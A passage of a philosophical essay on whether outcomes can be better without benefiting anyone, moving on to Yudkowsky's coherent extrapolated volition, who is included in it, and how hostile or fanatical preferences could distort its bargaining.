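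Egalitarians don't have to say that levelling down is better overall. Suppose one egalitarian values an outcome at its total welfare minus half the gap between the two people. Then (100, 50) has a value of 150 − 25 = 125 and (50, 50) has a value of 100, so the disaster makes things worse by 25. A second egalitarian, who subtracts twice the gap, would value (100, 50) at only 50 and count the disaster as an improvement. Both reject the Slogan, but only the second violates the third premise here.

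Prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are badly off, avoid the objection. If they add up the square roots of people's welfare, for instance, (100, 50) comes to about 17.1 and (50, 50) to about 14.1. They attach no value to equality in itself, so on their view nothing about the disaster is an improvement.

Temkin replies that the levelling-down objection gets much of its force from the Slogan, which is the principle in dispute. He accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world in which only some people are. But he denies that this gives anyone sufficient reason to blind people, because equality isn't the only thing that matters.

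His reply works against anyone who uses the Slogan as a premise. But many people see nothing good in the disaster before they have heard of any such principle, so they aren't assuming what they set out to prove. Their reaction, however, supports a much narrower conclusion, that equality has no value in itself. This explains the reaction just as well as the beneficiary requirement does, and leaves open whether beauty or desert has such value. Someone could reject equality because of (50, 50) and still agree with Moore about the two worlds.

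A defender of both equality and the requirement could say that equality benefits the worse-off person, because it is good for her not to have less than somebody else. Then (50, 50) is better for her in one respect. But if not being worse off than a stranger can be a benefit even when it changes nothing else in her life, perhaps living above a preserved mosaic can be a benefit too. In that case, the requirement would exclude very little.

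### Whether anything is good without being good for someone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard both hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone, so they would reject all of these counterexamples. Their opponents ask how such a view can compare different kinds of creature. If you can save either a person or a cat, you should presumably save the person. Moore could say that the development of human capacities is simply better. Someone who speaks only of what is good for people and what is good for cats needs another way to compare the two losses.

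Moore also thought that what people call "good for" Maria could only be something simply good located in her life. Donald Regan and Thomas Hurka have defended the simple notion of good more recently. If Moore was right, the beneficiary requirement means that whatever makes an outcome better must be located in somebody's life, and it is hard to see why location should matter so much. Moore's opponents will say that his account leaves out what makes the good Maria's.

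Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, allows that things can be good for people but denies that this is always what makes them good. Her main example is Gerrit Dou, an outstanding Dutch painter of the seventeenth century. Suppose he had become a chemist instead. He might have flourished just as well, and there were so many other masters that collectors and museum visitors could have learned as much and got as much pleasure from other paintings. Arguably, then, nobody would have been worse off. Yet anyone who appreciates Dou's work will think it would have been a great shame if he had not painted.

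Wolf distinguishes two senses of "good for" to explain how Dou's paintings could be said to benefit no one even though people enjoy them. In the *ordinary* sense, a dermatologist benefits the patients she cures, even if another doctor would have treated them just as well. In the *robust* sense, she benefits them only if they would otherwise have been worse off. Dou's paintings are good for viewers in the ordinary sense, but perhaps not in the robust sense.

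The beneficiary requirement compares outcomes, so it concerns benefit in the robust sense. If the world with Dou's paintings is better than the world in which he became a chemist, although nobody is better off, the requirement is false. (By Parfit's reasoning, a change of career in the seventeenth century would have changed who was born later, so we also have to suppose that it didn't.)

This example is less strange than Moore's worlds, but it works only if nobody has lost anything. People who say that it would have been a shame may be thinking of visitors who love a particular painting, and suspecting that no substitute would have meant as much to them. If we assume that the substitutes were just as rewarding for every viewer, the loss is harder to identify. Someone who values excellent paintings for their own sake will still see a loss, but someone who accepts the requirement probably won't.

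Wolf also argues that a swamp may be good for mosquitoes without being a good thing, since whether it is a good thing depends on whether the mosquitoes matter. If art were good only because it benefited its audience, its value would likewise depend on the audience's value. But Wolf thinks we can judge that Chopin's Nocturnes are worth preserving without having any opinion about whether people are good in themselves.

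Her other argument compares George Eliot's *Middlemarch* with Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. Many readers seem to enjoy Brown more. If we say that Eliot benefits them more, we will probably mention her insight, her prose and the depth of her characters, which are also what make *Middlemarch* the better novel. Wolf concludes that good art benefits people because it is good, rather than being good because it benefits them.

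Even if she is right about this, outcomes might never improve without somebody benefiting. Similarly, fire explains smoke, but there might still never be fire without smoke. So the argument about *Middlemarch* is not a counterexample to the beneficiary requirement, whereas the story about Dou is meant to be one.

Wolf also rejects Moore's view of unseen beauty. She thinks a great painting would not be worth saving if it were locked in a vault and would destroy itself as soon as anyone tampered with it, and that if human life had ended, the destruction of the Louvre would give us nothing further to regret. She believes art has value only if there are people who can appreciate it, though they don't have to be better off because it exists. She doesn't argue that mountains and species have value of this kind, but she thinks philosophers shouldn't dismiss the idea merely because nobody benefits.

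Theunissen, in *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, asks whether something that is good for a person in itself has to be good simply. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks it does, and gives the example of telling someone that it would be good for her to read a novel because it is really excellent. Theunissen replies that a reader responds to features such as the novel's formal interest, tenderness and restraint, not to goodness as such. These features may explain why reading the novel benefits her, without any additional property of being good simply.

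Theunissen goes further and identifies excellence with benefit, though she claims only to have answered one kind of argument against the view that being good is being good for someone. Her answer to the argument about *Middlemarch* is good, because Eliot's insight and prose could explain the benefit directly.

The case of Dou is different. Theunissen can say that each of his paintings is good because looking at it benefits people. It doesn't follow that a world with his paintings is better than one in which the same people benefit equally from other paintings. She could deny that it is better. Or she could accept that it is, and reject the beneficiary requirement while still holding that everything good is good for someone. Kraut and Korsgaard's claim is about whether a thing can be good at all, so it doesn't settle how to compare two outcomes that are equally good for everyone.

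### Which version the objection needs

An opponent of the non-beneficiary observer can avoid some of these cases by making a narrower claim. The same 100 villagers exist whether or not the mosaic survives, so the opponent needs to say only that when two outcomes contain the same people, and at least one person, one can be better only if it is better for somebody. The table shows which versions of the claim each case refutes for someone who agrees that conservation, the beautiful world and the world with Dou's paintings are better, and that it is better overall if the sinners don't prosper.

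| Version of the requirement | Moore's two worlds | Conserving resources | Sinners and saints | Dou's paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who ever exists | Refuted | Refuted if existing can't be better for someone than never existing | Refuted | Refuted |
| Only those who exist either way | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Same people in both outcomes | Not refuted | Not refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
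| Reasons only | Refuted if we would have a duty to create beauty | Refuted if existing can't be better for someone than never existing | Not refuted | Not refuted |

The narrower claim doesn't apply to Moore's example, because nobody exists in either of his worlds. But Moore argues that if beauty makes an empty world better, it also adds value to a world in which people live. It is hard to see why beauty should stop counting once people exist. The opponent could say that people's welfare always takes priority, so that beauty matters only when nobody would be better or worse off. The villagers could then have their day of rest. But if the mosaic could be preserved without making anyone better or worse off, preserving it would still make the outcome better, and even the narrower claim would be false.

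The version about reasons has a different drawback. It denies only that anybody has a reason to clear the drains, so it doesn't contradict the observer's preference for the mosaic. A consequentialist can't accept that denial once she agrees that the village with the mosaic is better.

Parfit's example suggests replacing the requirement with the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if, on the whole, the lives in it go better. Conservation satisfies this principle, because a million lives at 80 go better than a million at 40, whoever lives them, but preserving a mosaic that benefits nobody does not. So a person who gives up the beneficiary requirement only because of the non-identity problem can still reject the observer's preference for the mosaic. She can't do so if she also agrees with Moore about the beautiful world, with Temkin about the sinners or with Wolf about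 Dou, because in those cases the lives in the supposedly better outcome go no better.

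## Coherent extrapolated volition and whom it counts

People are unlikely to agree about Moore's two worlds or Temkin's sinners before somebody has to decide what a very powerful AI should do. In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky looked for a way to decide without settling such questions first. He thought programmers shouldn't write their own moral principles into the AI, since they have no more right than anyone else to choose for the whole species and would probably choose badly. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He proposed that programmers instead build the AI to work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky called this agreed part humankind's *coherent extrapolated volition*.

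### From one person's wish to everyone's

In the story of the two boxes, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it contains the diamond. Yudkowsky gives four explanations of why giving him box A wouldn't help him: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because of his guess, and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

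All four tests point to box B, but they can conflict in harder cases. If you took the drug in Heathwood's example, you might come to love a life that you would refuse today even with full knowledge, and have no regrets. Anyone who extrapolates a person's wishes has to decide which of these tests matters more.

Yudkowsky also imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer, how to write the code for an AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would give up many of his people's beliefs along the way. The code he wrote might depend on how those years went. But the present Fred already has a relevant wish, because he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

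To extrapolate a whole population, the AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want after improvements such as thinking faster and growing up together. Thinking faster includes thinking better. A man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. Growing up together means that the AI also has to model how people would influence each other, because nobody develops alone. The AI makes all these changes in its models, not in anyone's actual brain.

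Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how far such an estimate is from a plain wish like Fred's. He calls them ad hoc, and he expected to replace them.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, the AI can't simply conclude that you will or that you won't.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled person wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't.
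- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, while his rejection of killing Steve is at a medium distance because he would first have to lose much of his hatred.

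### What protects someone who still says no

Yudkowsky gives ageing as an example of a rule of nature he would like to change. Suppose that the extrapolated wishes of humankind strongly favour a world in which nobody grows old. Edith, who is eighty, has heard all the reasons for such a world and still wants to age and die as her parents did. She might change her mind if she were much better informed, or she might never change it.

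If she would change her mind, the distance between her present and extrapolated wishes gives her some protection. The farther away an extrapolated wish is, the less it should count in favour of a specific change. Her extrapolated wish to stop ageing isn't at a short distance, because she has heard the explanation and disagrees. Her present decision also counts for something, though Yudkowsky says that it may be overridden if her future self would be horrified by it.

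If no amount of information would change Edith's mind, she has to rely on the rule about coherence. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose that strengths add up. In a group of 100, 60 people who want something with a strength of 1 would lose to 10 who oppose it with a strength of 8, by 60 to 80. This helps Edith only if enough people feel as she does. Muddle could also count against her, because Yudkowsky gives muddled opposition less weight. That seems harsh, since many people have mixed feelings about death and still mean what they say about how they want to die.

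Spread, the unpredictability of humanity's future choices, may help Edith more. Where those choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. So if it isn't clear whether people like Edith would come to agree, the AI shouldn't decide for them.

Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, because the agreement an action needs depends on how much of the possible future it rules out. Preventing an asteroid from destroying a certain city rules out only a narrow set of futures, so it needs little agreement, while steering everyone into one narrow set needs a great deal. Forbidding everyone to age would rule out a very wide range of futures, so it should need more agreement than letting anyone have the treatment and letting Edith refuse it.

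He applies the same asymmetry to distant future selves. Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that they would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that people today can comprehend. Yudkowsky says this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. He trusts distant selves much more to warn people against something they would regret than to demand something specific.

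This protects Edith from having to eat cheesecake. But if she wants to throw out a stale cheesecake, the AI might stop her, and nobody could give her a reason she would understand. A warning can restrict a person's life as much as a command can. The asymmetry is easiest to defend when the warning prevents something irreversible, since people can still change their minds later.

None of these protections is guaranteed. Before publishing the text, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence and influence mostly shouldn't be part of the AI's starting procedure, but might instead be among the arrangements humankind would choose to live under. He worried that if changing the procedure required compromise from the beginning, a bad compromise would be almost impossible to remove. He wanted the AI to begin by asking what procedure humankind would want, and a strong enough agreement could then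 replace the original procedure entirely. Edith's protection would therefore depend on whether humankind's extrapolated wishes favoured protecting people like her.

The programmers could still refuse to start the AI. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. That might prevent a catastrophe, but a judge who thought the outcome good overall probably wouldn't stop it for Edith's sake.

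Two papers from 2026 propose protections for Edith that don't depend on anyone's extrapolated wishes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe Yudkowsky's proposal as "volitional all the way down", because what humanity would want is the only test of whether the AI is acting correctly. They want developers to train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If an idealised humanity approved of deceiving Edith for her own good, an AI following its wishes would deceive her, but an AI trained within these limits wouldn't. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human and ecological flourishing while letting actual users and communities decide what goals it should pursue for them. Edith could then turn down help with living longer. Respecting her choice is simpler when the AI is her own assistant than when it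 has to choose one policy for everybody.

### A definition of what is right, or a fair procedure

Yudkowsky denies that the AI's verdict would determine what was right. If it did, Edith would be mistaken to resist it. He says the AI's choices would have "no moral authority", and that a person who disagreed with them wouldn't have the slightest obligation to change her opinion. He describes the proposal as his attempt not to be a jerk. He also says he would refuse to help people get some things, however coherently they wanted them. So he doesn't accept the premise that an outcome is better whenever humankind's extrapolated will prefers it.

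But in the same text he comes closer to that premise when he writes about his own moral judgements. He says that all he can do is call right the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster, and so on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web page that Yudkowsky edited with others, separates the two ideas. *Extrapolated volition* is a theory of what "right" means, on which a person who asks what is right is asking what she would want if she were fully informed, had weighed every argument, and understood and controlled herself perfectly. *Coherent* extrapolated volition is a proposed goal for an AI, and it combines the wishes of many people.

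The theory of what "right" means is constitutive, but it doesn't make rightness change whenever people's wishes do. When a person uses the word "right", its meaning is fixed by what her mind at that moment would want after idealisation. If a drug made everyone want to commit murder tomorrow, murder wouldn't become right in the sense she uses the word today.

On this theory, the standard for Edith is her own extrapolated will, which may conflict with humankind's. If she would always reject a world without ageing, what she means by "right" gives her no reason to call that world right. She could still accept the procedure that led to it, as people accept the result of an election when they voted for the loser.

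Arbital compares coherent extrapolated volition to the experimental method. Suppose two scientists' figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would want an AI that assumes the other's figure or a compromise between the two, but both can accept an AI that weighs the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might agree on a method for finding out what they would all want. The AI would then act on the points where they agreed, such as that nobody should turn them into paperclips, and leave choices such as pizza toppings to each person.

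The comparison has a limit, because the electron has the same mass whichever scientists study it. A different group of people might have a different extrapolated will, and Arbital concedes that two people's extrapolated wishes may well conflict. Its answer is that Alice can't expect Carol and Dennis to support an AI that follows Alice's wishes and ignores Bob's. Giving everyone a share is the obvious arrangement for them to settle on. (Economists call an obvious meeting point of this kind a *Schelling point*.)

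This is a reasonable case for a fair procedure among people who have to agree with one another, but it doesn't show that the result is good for those who had no part in the agreement. Arbital nonetheless calls coherent extrapolated volition the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, if the programmers are extremely confident they can give it such a complicated goal. It recommends a simpler, more limited task for the first such AI.

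### Who counts, and who is only affected

Arbital would extrapolate all living humans and nobody else. It gives different reasons for different groups:

| Group | Do their wishes count? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who know about the project | Yes | They can support it, oppose it or fight over it |
| Young children, uncontacted tribes and frozen patients whom doctors could revive | Yes | They will live in the resulting world, ignoring them seems unfair, and their relatives might object |
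| The dead | No | They can't protest, and the living could decide to include them |
| Animals | No | They can't protest, their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and humans could decide to protect them |
| Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe | No | They can't protest from there, their wishes might be alien, and humans could decide to include them |

Animals are the most important case, because an AI that reshaped the Earth would affect so many of them. Arbital first argues that people could be wrong to think animals matter morally, and that including animals from the start would make that mistake hard to undo. If animals do matter, better-informed humans will presumably realise it, and their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Arbital also argues that caring about an animal's welfare doesn't require giving it a say. An extrapolated animal might want to become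 an emperor and rule over other suffering animals.

Arbital admits that both arguments would also justify extrapolating only the wishes of the project's contributors. The contributors could be wrong to think everyone else's wishes should count, and everyone else might want something horrible. If the contributors ought to include everyone, extrapolating their wishes would correct the omission too.

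Its case for excluding animals therefore depends mainly on a third argument. Some people care about animals and others don't, and programmers who want to be fair to both have no special reason to take one side. Those who care can use their share of influence to protect animals. A small share may be enough, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, and a small but determined minority could outweigh those who would.

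In this argument, the question is a dispute between humans, so the animals' own stake matters only if some human defends it. Infants can't protest or withdraw their support either, but Arbital includes them because leaving out powerless living people seems unfair. Animals are powerless too, many of them will also live in the resulting world, and some have owners who would take offence if they were left out.

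A commenter on Arbital's page objects to the boundary from the opposite direction, arguing that if the aim is to stop people from fighting over the AI, the most powerful people should get the most influence because they have the most to lose from an equal vote. The commenter adds that someone rich might want votes in proportion to present influence, someone old-fashioned might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. Counting "all living humans" has the advantage of simplicity. But if fairness is the reason for including infants and denying billionaires extra votes, it is hard to set fairness aside when deciding whether to include chimpanzees.

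The example of infants also shows that counting someone's wishes may not be enough to protect her. Yudkowsky considered letting each person's extrapolated will govern only that person's life. He pointed out that a six-month-old doesn't have a wish to grow into an adult human. That plan is in her genes and her parents' minds. If an AI enhanced only the infant's own mind, it might produce a kind of super-infant instead of the person she would have become. He expected most people's extrapolated wishes to prevent this, which is one reason he preferred a collective procedure. Infants would therefore depend, as animals would, on what other people wanted for them, even though the infants' own wishes counted.

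### If most people turn out to be selfish

Relying on humans to protect everyone else works only if enough humans would want to. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would be kind, even after extrapolation. The rest might support a rule letting anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The rule wouldn't disadvantage anyone with a vote, except by upsetting the kind minority.

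Arbital develops this into what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of people, however well the AI extrapolated their wishes, would accept a world in which they had rights but could create and hurt artificial people. Suppose also that they would enjoy this power so much that their wishes would outweigh the strong opposition of the other 10 per cent, who include the people building the AI.

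In that case, the usual reasons for giving everyone control look weak. Being fair to the majority would be unfair to the artificial people. Excluding the majority wouldn't betray any supporters, because by hypothesis the selfish majority neither helped with the project nor had to permit it. And the builders would see the majority's extrapolated will as no wiser than their own.

Yudkowsky originally thought it dangerous to adjust the procedure to rule out this result, because the programmers could easily exclude something better than they realised. They could switch the AI off, but they couldn't steer it. Arbital instead proposes a staged veto:

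1. The AI works out what all living humans would want, ignoring any worry they might have that someone will check the result.
2. It works out what the contributors to the project would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can only approve or reject the first result.
3. If they approve it, the AI acts on it.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out whatever parts of people's wills would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if they had unchecked power.
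5. The contributors approve or reject this second result.
6. If they approve it, the AI acts on it. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors aren't supposed to reject the first result just because they expect to prefer the second. At each stage the AI would disregard such strategic reasons, so that they vote on whether the result is too horrible to allow.

A selfish man might complain about losing part of his vote at the fourth step. Arbital replies that he can't consistently object to the contributors acting unilaterally against him, since he would do the same to them. This seems a good answer to his complaint, but it doesn't settle what he owes anyone else.

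The filter's effect also depends on who counts as "others". Suppose someone with unlimited power would be considerate to every human being but would keep artificial people as slaves. If "others" means other humans, he passes the filter, and so might most of the 90 per cent. If it includes artificial people, the filter removes his wish to enslave them, but then the programmers have decided, before asking humankind, that artificial people matter. They avoided deciding the same about animals because they wanted to be fair to people who disagreed.

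At the second step, the artificial people depend on the contributors' extrapolated consciences. If most contributors also turned out to be selfish, they would approve the original result. A veto by people who care about the victims is better than none, but it doesn't give the victims a say.

### Including every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues that the victims' wishes should count directly. Under Moret's proposal, *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would try to do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they had thought much more, in better circumstances. Sentient beings are those that can have good or bad experiences, and they may include digital minds.

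Moret compares extrapolating only the volition of humans with extrapolating only that of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Although men might decide, after enough reflection, to give equal weight to women's interests, few people would accept a procedure that left women to rely on this if one that included them were available. He thinks the same objection applies to making animals depend on human goodwill.

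This is a strong reply to Arbital's claim that humans would correct their own mistakes. A defender of Arbital's claim could answer that women can protest and animals can't. But Moret points out that people making this choice in an earlier century might have excluded many powerless humans on the same grounds. They would have done better to consider who could suffer from the decision.

Moret's other argument is about the scale of possible suffering. He defines risks of astronomical suffering as risks of events that would cause vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets, where many of the animals might live mostly miserable lives. An AI might also run huge numbers of detailed simulations containing minds, or develop internal programs that could suffer without anyone realising it. Digital minds would be easier to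 copy than humans, less able to resist, and harder to recognise as suffering. Moret argues that even a small chance of so much suffering is a strong reason to count the potential victims, though he doesn't claim that such outcomes are likely.

Moret cites factory farming, in which people cause immense suffering for the pleasure of eating meat, as evidence that humans might not protect them. The evidence is relevant but limited, because extrapolation is supposed to correct ignorance and thoughtlessness. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that wiser people might come to see as terrible crimes. Someone who expects people's views to change in this way will be less worried than Moret, but she has to be very confident of it to leave so many beings without any other protection.

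Deciding how the AI should include beings that don't yet exist is difficult. If it tried to satisfy the wishes of everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create eight trillion digital minds that wanted only for a certain light to stay on. They would outnumber eight billion humans by a thousand to one, and the AI could satisfy nearly everyone by leaving the light on. Moret avoids this by having the AI act on the wishes of those who exist at the time, and include new beings only once they exist. Present beings would know this when they decided which new ones to create. This removes the AI's own reason for creating easily satisfied minds, but a dominant group could still want to create many minds that shared its wishes, to strengthen its position later.

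Moret also considers the objection that extrapolated predators might have violent wishes. He replies that their victims would also count and would want very strongly not to suffer. He thinks extrapolating a squirrel is possible in principle if extrapolating a human is, since the AI has to improve both minds beyond their present abilities.

The doubts about whether an informed self still represents the actual person are even more serious for a squirrel. Nobody knows what a squirrel would want after considering every moral argument, or whether the resulting mind would have much to do with squirrels. But Moret's main argument doesn't depend on answering these questions, because it relies almost entirely on the wish not to suffer, which the squirrel already has. An AI could give weight to that interest without asking what an extrapolated squirrel would think about the future of humanity. Arbital's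 objection about animal emperors would then no longer apply, though its objection to taking sides between humans would remain.

Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build the sentientist version. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to detect their suffering. A programming error that reversed the AI's goal would be especially terrible, because the AI would try to bring about the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. If some of the people in charge strongly preferred to count only humans, pressing for the sentientist version could provoke a backlash that left animals and digital minds worse off than before.

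## Extrapolated wishes about how other people should fare

Adding squirrels or digital minds to the extrapolation base would make their wishes count, but others in the base could still want them to suffer. People face the same danger from one another. Extrapolation removes some hostile wishes, such as Fred's wish to kill Steve, which came from a hatred that Fred hoped to lose. It may not remove Boris's wish for people who torture for amusement to suffer, because he isn't wrong about any fact and may be glad that he cares about such things. If his wish survives idealisation, the combined will includes a wish for Hale to suffer.

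### Preferences about one's own share and about other people's

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, which are about what one will enjoy oneself, from *external preferences*, which are about which goods and opportunities other people should have. He thought that counting external preferences corrupts utilitarianism.

Suppose that a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and that some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their preference counts the swimmers twice, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from an admirer's. In another example, racists want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient even though a black patient needs it more. If their preference counts, the black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how little other people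 respect him. Dworkin thought that much of utilitarianism's appeal comes from the idea that it treats everybody as an equal, and that counting external preferences, which are about what other people get, undermines this. He also doubted that a real government could separate external preferences from people's preferences about what they get themselves, so he defended individual rights as a protection against the external ones.

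H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that the admirer of athletes has only one vote, like everyone else, and that ignoring it would mean counting her for nothing. Hart counted the votes correctly, but the black patient objects that his treatment depends on other people's opinion of his worth. The patient could make this objection even if every racist had exactly one vote.

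John Harsanyi excluded fewer wishes. His impartial observer maximises an average that leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice but includes kind wishes for other people. Harsanyi thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of a moral community. A malicious person still belongs to that community, but his malice has no claim to be counted. It is unclear whether this rules out Boris's wish, since he would describe it as a concern for justice and deny that he bears Hale any malice.

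### A parliament of extrapolated delegates

If hostile wishes do count, the harm they can cause depends on the rule for combining wishes. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) originally proposed one such rule for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide. If she thinks egoism is 90 per cent likely to be correct and utilitarianism 10 per cent, she will mostly live selfishly. But she might donate part of her income, because the utilitarian delegates can give way on other matters to get what they care about most.

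Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore added that the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. The egoists then think that they have a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so they offer the utilitarians something to avoid that risk. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a real lottery, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning, partly because it protects minorities from the tyranny of the majority.

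Arbital cites Bostrom's parliament to explain how a few people who care intensely about animals could protect them under coherent extrapolated volition. In this version, the delegates represent extrapolated people instead of moral theories. Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this parliament would equally help a few people who care intensely about hurting others.

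He imagines a small group of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. To keep other problems out of the way, he assumes that every delegate represents her person perfectly. The bargaining then goes as follows:

1. Unless there is a deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, because they believe that even a few votes give it some chance.
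2. The heretics' delegates have to treat that chance as real too.
3. The fanatics would swap a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. Most heretics would rather face the lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum, so their delegates agree to vote for it.
5. The lesser punishment wins almost unanimously.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates an enormous number of minds for each heretic to care about, and then torments them.

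Bostrom's original proposal doesn't have this problem in practice because, as Cederborg (2025) notes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, it would be surprising if one of the moral theories a person found plausible demanded suffering for the others. Among billions of people, however, some do want others to suffer.

### What one per cent could demand

In a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and put numbers on it. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, which is worth −100 to each of its victims. The other 99 per cent would create something good, worth +1 to each of them. If a randomly chosen person became dictator, the expected value for someone in the majority would be

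0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

A future worth nothing is slightly better than that, so the majority would rather let the 1 per cent use every resource in the universe as they like, provided they hurt nobody, than risk the draw.

The worse the threatened hell, the worse the deal that the majority would accept:

| Value of the hell to each victim | Value of the random draw to the majority |
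|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

In the last row, the majority would accept a future worth −9, much as the heretics accept the lesser punishment. Making the fanatics rarer helps only if the harm they want has a limit, because fanatics who were 0.1 per cent of the population would have the same leverage as 1 per cent if the hell they wanted were about ten times as bad.

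A reader who reviewed Cederborg's post suggested a smaller case with five people and some cake. Four of them would share out the cake, which is worth 1 to each of the four, while the fifth would spank the others, which is worth −4 to each. If one of the five is picked at random to decide, the expected value to each of the four is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so they lose nothing by giving the fifth all the cake instead.

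These sums hold only if the hostile wishes are sincere and survive extrapolation. The majority must also care only about expected value, on a scale where 0 means getting nothing, and its members must agree about what would be good. If they disagreed, a draw that one of them won would be worth less to the rest, and they would be even more willing to give in.

The most doubtful assumption is that the worst outcome is a hundred times as bad as the best is good. This may be true of human beings as they are now, but an AI that could redesign minds might make them capable of happiness as intense as any agony. If the good future were worth +100, the draw would be worth 99 − 1 = 98 to the majority, and the fanatics could demand very little.

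The calculation also gives only the worst deal that the majority would accept. The fanatics have just a 1 per cent chance of winning the same draw, so they should accept anything they value a little more than that chance. Many deals lie between these limits, including some in which the majority keeps nearly everything. Yudkowsky writes that the 1 per cent "can demand all resources be used their way", but it doesn't follow from his numbers that the majority would have to agree.

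Cederborg has a milder example that doesn't need such extreme numbers. Bill believes that everybody else deserves to suffer, but he will give up on harming them in return for something he wants. The worse the harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for. Even if Bill never gets everything, it is hard to defend a procedure that rewards him for wishing greater harm on people.

The bargain with the fanatics might not benefit even the fanatics. On Barrett's theory, getting what you want is good for you only to the extent that you wanted it for your own sake. A fanatic who thinks heresy should be punished may not want the punishment for anyone's sake. If so, extrapolating the will of all humankind could lead to an outcome that is worse for nearly everyone than the majority's plan and better for none of the people affected.

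### Counting a wish only if it is kind or welcome

Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI's counting it. The same rule protects everyone whose wishes the AI combines. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so the AI ignores it, and Steve's delegate has no reason to offer them concessions.

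This filter differs from both Dworkin's and Harsanyi's:

| Wish | Dworkin | Harsanyi | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist wants a stranger to be in pain | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts only if the stranger approves |
| Someone who admires athletes wants swimmers to have a pool | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts if it expresses concern for the swimmers, or they approve |
| A mother wants her daughter to be happy | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
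| Boris wants Hale to suffer for his crime | Doesn't count | Unclear | Counts only if Hale approves |

The mother's wish for her daughter's happiness is an easy case. The case is harder if she wants her daughter to become a surgeon, sincerely believing that this would be good for her, while the daughter wants to play in a band. The mother's wish expresses concern, so it counts whether or not her daughter approves. Edith, who wants to grow old and die as her parents did, is in a similar position to the daughter. If billions of people want her to live for ever because they care about her, the filter keeps all their wishes.

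The filter therefore needs an account of welfare. A fanatic might believe that suffering purifies a heretic's soul. If he is wrong about what suffering does to people, extrapolation should correct his belief. But he may think that a penitent life is better for a person than a happy one, even if it makes her miserable. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the terms would exclude the fanatics, and he is probably right about the ones in his example, who want to hurt heretics as much as possible. It is less clear whether such a reading would exclude a fanatic who claims to want what is best for them.

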